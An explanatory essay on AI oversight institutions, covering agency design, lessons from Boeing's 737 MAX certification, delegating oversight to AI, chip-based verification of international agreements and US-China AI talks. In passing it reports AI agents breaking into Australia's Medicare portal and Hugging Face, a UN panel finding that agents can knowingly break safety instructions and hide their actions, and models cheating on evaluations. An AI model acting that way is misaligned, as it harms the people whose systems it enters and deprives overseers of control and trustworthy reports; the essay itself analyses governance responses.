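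The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the center still had no permanent leader and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money, which it seems to need. Transformer reports that the center apparently tested Anthropic's restricted models days before they went offline in June, but that its evaluations had little effect on the government's decision.

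### The Boeing 737 MAX

An agency that is short of experts can let a company's own employees do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done this for decades. From 2009, Boeing employed and managed a unit of engineers who could approve parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf. The unit grew to about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of roughly 40 oversaw it.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed near Jakarta, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing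 worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, MCAS contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157 people.

In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that Boeing employees had worried in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more scrutiny and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as part of an existing system, and a Boeing engineer who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed.

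Boeing also withheld evidence. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA and kept assuming that pilots would react within four seconds. It later made MCAS much more powerful, but the FAA officials who agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual did not know how much it had changed.

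In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the engineers acting for the FAA reported experiencing undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request on other safety questions. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX as meeting its rules, and the committee concluded that a system that could approve such an aircraft was flawed.

Since Congress changed the law in December 2020, the FAA must approve the engineers a company chooses to act on the FAA's behalf and give them advisers from its own staff. Managers who interfere with these engineers can face penalties, and the FAA must examine critical design features and assumptions about pilots before delegating work on them. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against the engineers, for example through their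 pay.

Ending delegation would be expensive. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. An AI agency will also have to use developers' staff and test results, but it can learn from how delegation failed at Boeing. It could accept routine tests but repeat those that matter most to a release decision. It could also require developers to submit unfavourable results, approve the employees who vouch for the evidence, and speak to them without their managers present. Its own staff would need to understand the model well enough to know which results to question.

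### Protecting an oversight body

Legislators can make an oversight body harder to weaken, but each protection has drawbacks. If a director had a five-year term and the president could dismiss them only for misconduct, they could not have lost the job after four days because of a previous employer. The same protection would keep a poor director in place and make it harder for a newly elected government to change policy. In the United States, courts may also strike it down, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has weakened limits on the president's power to dismiss officials.

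A compulsory levy on developers would protect the budget from annual political disputes. Six developers could cover IFP's $84 million estimate by paying $14 million each, about 0.4% of the minimum annual AI spending for a "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act. Unlike a company that hires its own auditor, a developer could not stop paying after a critical report.

Fees can still give an industry influence. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration for reviews, and the agency has agreed to deadlines in return. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, though the agency disputed their data. A legislature that gives up control of a budget also loses a way to discipline a bad agency. It can also take back the protection that independent funding gives, as Congress did in 2025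 when it cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's maximum funding by almost half.

The risk of capture is greater if the industry also runs the overseer. According to Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are funding and building a safety body modelled on the American securities industry's self-regulator. A government commission oversees that self-regulator, but no agency would oversee the AI body.

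When an agency publishes the reasons for a decision, outsiders can check it and later officials can learn from it. Writing the reasons takes staff time, and publishing them could reveal security flaws to attackers. To reduce that risk, the agency could publish a summary and give the full version to a court or a legislative committee. Senator Budd's office released a letter urging the White House to let CAISSI, which the letter calls by its previous name, publish its research where possible.

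Judicial review lets companies and the public challenge an agency that ignores evidence or exceeds its powers. It is slow, and companies with large legal budgets can use it most. An agency that expects a lawsuit over every decision may become too cautious. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws, so a vague AI statute would leave more of the important choices to judges.

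Scheduled reviews help with the Collingridge dilemma by letting legislators write a rule early and correct it as they learn more. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year and the whole law every four years from 2029. Each review takes staff time and gives companies another chance to lobby for weaker rules.

A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless the legislature renews it, whereas a review leaves the rule in force by default. Sunset clauses remove obsolete rules but can also end useful ones by accident. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew a programme that protected dangerous chemicals from terrorists, and federal inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 facilities. For AI, a sunset clause would suit a specific technical rule, such as a computing threshold, better than the agency's power to stop a dangerous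 model. If the threshold lapsed, the agency could still stop dangerous models while legislators wrote a new one.

### How easily orders and statutes change

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and did not need Congress's approval to do so. The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, which suggests that an organisation with staff and a budget can outlast the order that gave it much of its work.

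Instructions to government agencies are also easy to replace. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 federal memorandum that required agencies to notify people affected by their AI systems and let them opt out. The memorandum that replaced it in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept the duty to list the systems and the right to appeal.

Changing the EU's AI Act took longer. The law's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had to approve it, and the National Law Review reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The main duties will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI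 in products such as medical devices from August 2028.

The American order was revoked in a day. The European change took eight months, which gave opponents time to argue against it in public, and it only postponed the duties. But a statute offers limited certainty if legislators can change it days before it applies, and companies that had prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to. A statute is also harder than an order to correct when it is wrong. A company's own policy may be the easiest of all to change, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its promise to pause.

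An AI law could combine the two by establishing the agency, its powers and its duty to publish reasons, while letting the agency update technical details by regulation. American agencies usually have to publish a proposal and consider public comments before adopting or repealing a regulation. That takes longer than signing an order but is usually quicker than passing a law.

### Public participation and legitimacy

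Protecting an agency from politicians also makes it less answerable to voters. Austin argues that a few executives and officials are privately making decisions about AI that most people would reject. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The poll is good evidence that people want oversight, but an agency cannot learn from it how strict a standard should be or how much delay the public would accept.

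The case for participation is strongest when a decision depends on values. Engineers can estimate the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon, but their training does not qualify them to decide how much of that risk society should accept in return for better medicine. People affected by a system may also know things that officials do not. A nurse may notice that a hospital's AI tool fails with patients who speak little English.

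Participation has practical problems too. Companies can pay staff to answer every consultation, while most people do not know that one is happening. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments in a 2017 federal consultation on internet rules were fake. AI now makes convincing fakes cheaper to produce. A panel of randomly chosen citizens who hear from experts on several sides would be harder for companies or fake commenters to dominate, but it costs more and can consider only a few questions. Security-sensitive evidence would have to stay out of most public hearings.

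Gaikwad and colleagues warn that governments may win trust before they offer people any protection. They studied North Carolina's rules for its own AI systems, reading 49 documents from 19 states and interviewing nine members of North Carolina's AI council. The state tells its agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but its policy gives those people no right to enforce this. The researchers distinguish a duty that lets the state see what its systems are doing from a right that lets a person challenge a decision and get it corrected. A frontier AI agency could offer such a right by letting people harmed by a model request an investigation and requiring a written answer.

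### When to delegate oversight to AI

An agency whose work grows faster than its staff will want to use AI to read documents, run tests and look for incidents. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from American administrative law, which governs the powers that legislatures give to expert agencies. Congress and the courts know less than an agency about its subject, and the agency may pursue aims of its own. People overseeing an advanced AI system face a similar problem.

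When Congress delegates a task, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the courts expect Congress to explicitly authorize decisions of major importance. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI. A government could give a system a specific task with a clear aim, but leave decisions such as the military use of autonomous AI to people, or at least require close human direction.

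Procedure can partly make up for a lack of expertise. A judge who cannot tell whether a chemical is safe can still check whether the agency considered the evidence, answered important comments and gave its real reasons at the time. Caputo would also require AI systems to explain their decisions and take account of public comments. He adds that researchers may eventually be able to examine an AI system's reasoning more directly than anyone can examine an official's.

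Caputo applies these principles to deciding when a developer must carry out a full risk evaluation. An AI system could study the evidence and propose a threshold, and an accountable person would decide whether to adopt it. A system could also divide a limited budget for attempts to break a model's safeguards, but people would approve any large change. He calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law will not fit every problem in AI governance.

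AI systems are least comparable to human officials in how they give reasons for their decisions. A language model can write a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how it reached its decision, and researchers cannot yet reliably tell when this happens. Human approval may not help if the reviewer has 1.2 seconds for each case. An AI system also cannot answer for a bad decision by losing its job, as an official can, so a named person would have to remain responsible.

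AI could also make an agency more dependent on the companies it oversees. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, relied on an OpenAI model that had taken part in it. An agency could reduce this risk by using models from several developers and having people check a random sample of the results. Suppose a model classified 70,000 messages as harmless, and people who checked 300 of them found no mistakes. The error rate would probably be below 1%, but the model could still have missed nearly 700 important messages. To bring that number down to about 70, the agency would have to check about 3,000 messages without finding a mistake.

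## Authority and verification between countries

Even a well-staffed national agency has authority only over what happens in its own country. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, Australian officials had no say in how the company had trained or tested it. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn, but only within the EU.

A developer can also avoid a national rule by using computers in another country. Until November, Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The US Commerce Department then moved to restrict this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A finished model is even easier to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive.

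Governments also fear that restraint will help their rivals. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to slow down their developers. Each scores the outcome as 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it slows down alone. Racing gives each country a higher score whatever the other does, so both race and score 1, though both would prefer 3. Under an agreement to slow down, both could score 3 if each could check that the other was complying.

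People who disagree about international governance often disagree about these scores. A government that expected a race to end in disaster even for the winner would slow down without an agreement, while one that thought the danger was small would see little reason to sign one.

### What the proposed bodies would do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of institution. One would build scientific consensus, another would set standards and possibly monitor compliance, a third would spread access to AI, and a fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety. Later proposals mostly fit these categories, although standard-setting and inspection differ enough to consider separately.

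A scientific body assesses the evidence but does not tell governments what to do. The usual model for such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which takes several years to complete each major assessment. Ho and colleagues worried that an AI panel would have little established research to draw on and could become politicised.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries whose regulators enforce minimum standards on their own AI developers. The organisation would check the regulators and would not have to inspect any company. Other countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them AI chips.

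Aviation already works partly this way. In 2021 the American aviation regulator found that its Mexican counterpart did not meet international standards, so Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in 2023. The penalty worked because Mexican airlines needed the American market, but few countries could put similar pressure on the United States or China.

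The French president, Emmanuel Macron, made a similar proposal in a video message to a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he wanted to make market access conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. At the same summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wants independent tests of advanced models and reports of serious incidents across borders, but would let countries keep different rules as long as they were compatible. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* notes that Guterres's call was an appeal rather than an agreement, and that there was no evidence of commitments from Washington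 or Beijing.

An inspection agency would check for itself what developers were doing. One of the strictest proposals came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence an extreme danger. Under its draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Countries would have to use monitored facilities to house any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The low limits would leave a wide safety margin, but inspectors would have to watch many universities and ordinary businesses as well as frontier developers.

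Governments could also build advanced AI, or at least study its safety, in a shared laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. If every member received the results, none would have to fear that another member was getting ahead. But CERN costs its members little more than a billion Swiss francs a year, while a "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act averages at least $3.3 billion a year in AI spending. A laboratory with a smaller budget could still do safety research, but Ho and colleagues warn that it might draw researchers away from the companies with the most capable models, and that those companies might refuse it access.

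Guterres has proposed a fund to spread access to AI, with initial pledges of about $3 billion. Poorer countries may have little reason to accept safety rules written elsewhere unless they also get some of the benefits. But Ho and colleagues point out that wider access to powerful models can also spread dangerous capabilities.

### How nuclear safeguards work

People who want international inspections of AI often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. They aim to notice in time if a "significant quantity" is missing, which is roughly enough for one bomb, or 8 kilograms in the case of plutonium. If something is wrong, the agency's 35-member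 board decides whether the country has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

North Korea's case shows that the later steps can fail even when the earlier ones work. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, but the agency's samples suggested that it had separated more. North Korea refused to let inspectors examine two sites, and in April 1993 the board referred the case to the Security Council. The council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

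After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that they had missed while checking the material Iraq had declared. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it, including to places those countries have not declared.

### What each step would require for AI

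Countries would probably verify an AI agreement by counting specialised chips, much as they track plutonium under nuclear agreements. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

| Step | AI counterpart | Is there a working method? |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Countries list their large data centres and the chips in them | Mostly, using sales and ownership records |
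| Inspection of hardware | Inspectors check that the chips are where the country says | Yes for declared chips, but not for hidden ones |
| Inspection of use | Inspectors check what the chips computed | No |
| Finding | A board decides whether a country broke the agreement | Only for simple limits that inspectors can measure |
| Referral | The board sends the case to a body that can act | No suitable body exists |
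| Response | Other countries cut off chips or access to markets | Perhaps against smaller countries, but not against the United States or China |

Countries would have to agree on how many chips count as a significant quantity for the declaration. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a developer can get from an H100. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 of these chips for 90 days, or 8,000 for a year. A limit of 10,000 chips per site would therefore not cover the year-long run.

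The right number would also keep falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If this continued for three years, a developer could match the performance of the 32,000-chip run with about 1,400 of the same chips. By contrast, the IAEA has been able to use the same figure for plutonium for decades.

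Inspectors could check declared chips by sampling. If a country declared 2 million chips but had secretly moved 1% of them, inspectors who tried to locate 300 randomly chosen chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Even a 1% shortfall matters, because those 20,000 chips could complete the 10²⁶ run in under five months.

This sampling would not reveal chips that the country never declared, which is the problem inspectors had in Iraq. Inspectors could compare declarations with manufacturers' sales records, but those would not show smuggled chips or chips made in secret factories. They could also look for unusual electricity use, but 20,000 H100s need only about 28 megawatts, including cooling, and many ordinary data centres use more.

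Checking what the chips have been doing is even harder. A chip that has trained a dangerous model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to check that they produced the same fingerprints. The developer could not easily pass off a large run as a small one, but today's chips would need new security features, and the inspected country might try to tamper with them.

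In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features in chips, separate devices that monitor chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Using several would help because a country would have to defeat them all to cheat undetected. But they found that developers had not yet built or seriously tested many of the technologies. In the meantime, evaluators placed inside companies could add some evidence if governments trusted them.

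Governments with perfect information about a training run might still disagree about whether it broke a rule. Inspectors could say whether the run exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but a rule against dangerous capabilities would require a judgement about the model. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. Each rival government would have a reason to prefer the method that favoured its own companies.

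The last two steps are political. The United States and China can both veto action by the Security Council, so referring either country to it would achieve little. Other countries have some economic power over them. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American developers use, and the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce them, but Taiwan and the Netherlands both depend on the United States for their security.

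### What existed by December 2026

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the most developed of the new global bodies. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that its findings do not need UN approval. Governments, by contrast, approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line. The AI panel does not cover military uses.

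A preliminary UN report published in July found that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15%, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The report also warned that many countries could not evaluate advanced models for themselves. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover most frontier development, but most of the world would have to trust them to enforce it.

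The panel published a brief on the incident in September, two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The panel concluded that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control. The panel worked very fast for an international scientific body, but it has no regulatory powers and cannot make a company hand over evidence that earlier investigators did not see. A fuller report is due in 2027.

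National testing bodies also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began under another name in November 2024. Its ten initial members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. The network has no power to inspect anyone, but its members have tested models together, including in different languages, to find out why their results differ. Countries would need to resolve such differences before they could rely on one another's tests.

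China has started the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* reports that it began in July with 29 members and soon had 37. The American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies for the AI industry, has 26 signatories. The editorial compares the two to Cold War alliances but notes that Pax Silica is not binding and that Kazakhstan has joined both.

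### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held the first of the new talks. A day later the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence". According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would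 share.

The channel's usefulness will depend largely on which incidents trigger it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that the governments could use it when an agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's criterion but probably wouldn't be serious enough for the focus Chan expects. Triolo's broader trigger seems better, because a government that finds a foreign agent in its systems may assume that the other government sent it, even if the agent has done no damage.

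Triolo adds that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. In the United States, no general federal law requires frontier developers to do this. OpenAI also took about eight weeks to discover the Medicare breach, so a hotline could not have carried a warning before then.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's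 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

In early December there was still little public sign that the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Enforcement and sovereignty

Sceptics argue that an agreement nobody can enforce would restrain only the countries that keep their promises. The example of North Korea supports their case, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept punishment from an international body. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries' current relationship allows. He argued that China is behind in AI but close enough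 to believe it can catch up.

One reply is that rivals can enforce an agreement by threatening to leave it. In the earlier example, suppose that inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a country that races in secret, and that the other country then starts racing too. A cheat scores 4 if it succeeds and 1 if it is caught, so its expected score is:

4(1 − *d*) + *d* = 4 − 3*d*

If *d* is more than one third, this is less than the 3 the country would get from keeping the agreement. Inspectors could therefore miss many violations and still deter cheating. But if a secret lead could become permanent, a country might value it at 10 instead of 4, and inspectors would then need at least a 78% chance of catching the violation in time. Nobody can promise that, because there is no reliable way to find hidden chips or check what they computed.

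The United States and the Soviet Union relied on this kind of mutual threat in their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. For 13 years, each country stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violating it, but by then the two sides had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles.

That treaty may be a better precedent for the United States and China than the IAEA. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to accept full inspections, but an AI agreement would achieve little unless the strongest countries accepted them.

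A separate objection is that international oversight would infringe on national sovereignty. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Inspectors could also learn military or commercial secrets, or help someone steal a model's weights. Trager's certification scheme would reduce these risks by leaving inspections of companies to national regulators. But rival countries would then have to trust each other's regulators, which the United States and China may be unwilling to do.

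Talks without inspections are easier to accept. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that some Americans doubt such talks serve US interests, but that former officials argue they give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. China would presumably learn about American weaknesses too.

A lack of international rules can itself threaten the sovereignty of smaller countries. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that her government needs a way to switch off the AI it buys. She wants the off switch to be a condition of purchase. A government could demand this without a treaty, but a small country has little bargaining power unless it buys jointly with others. The switch would also control only the systems the country had bought, and would not stop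 an agent that attacked from abroad.
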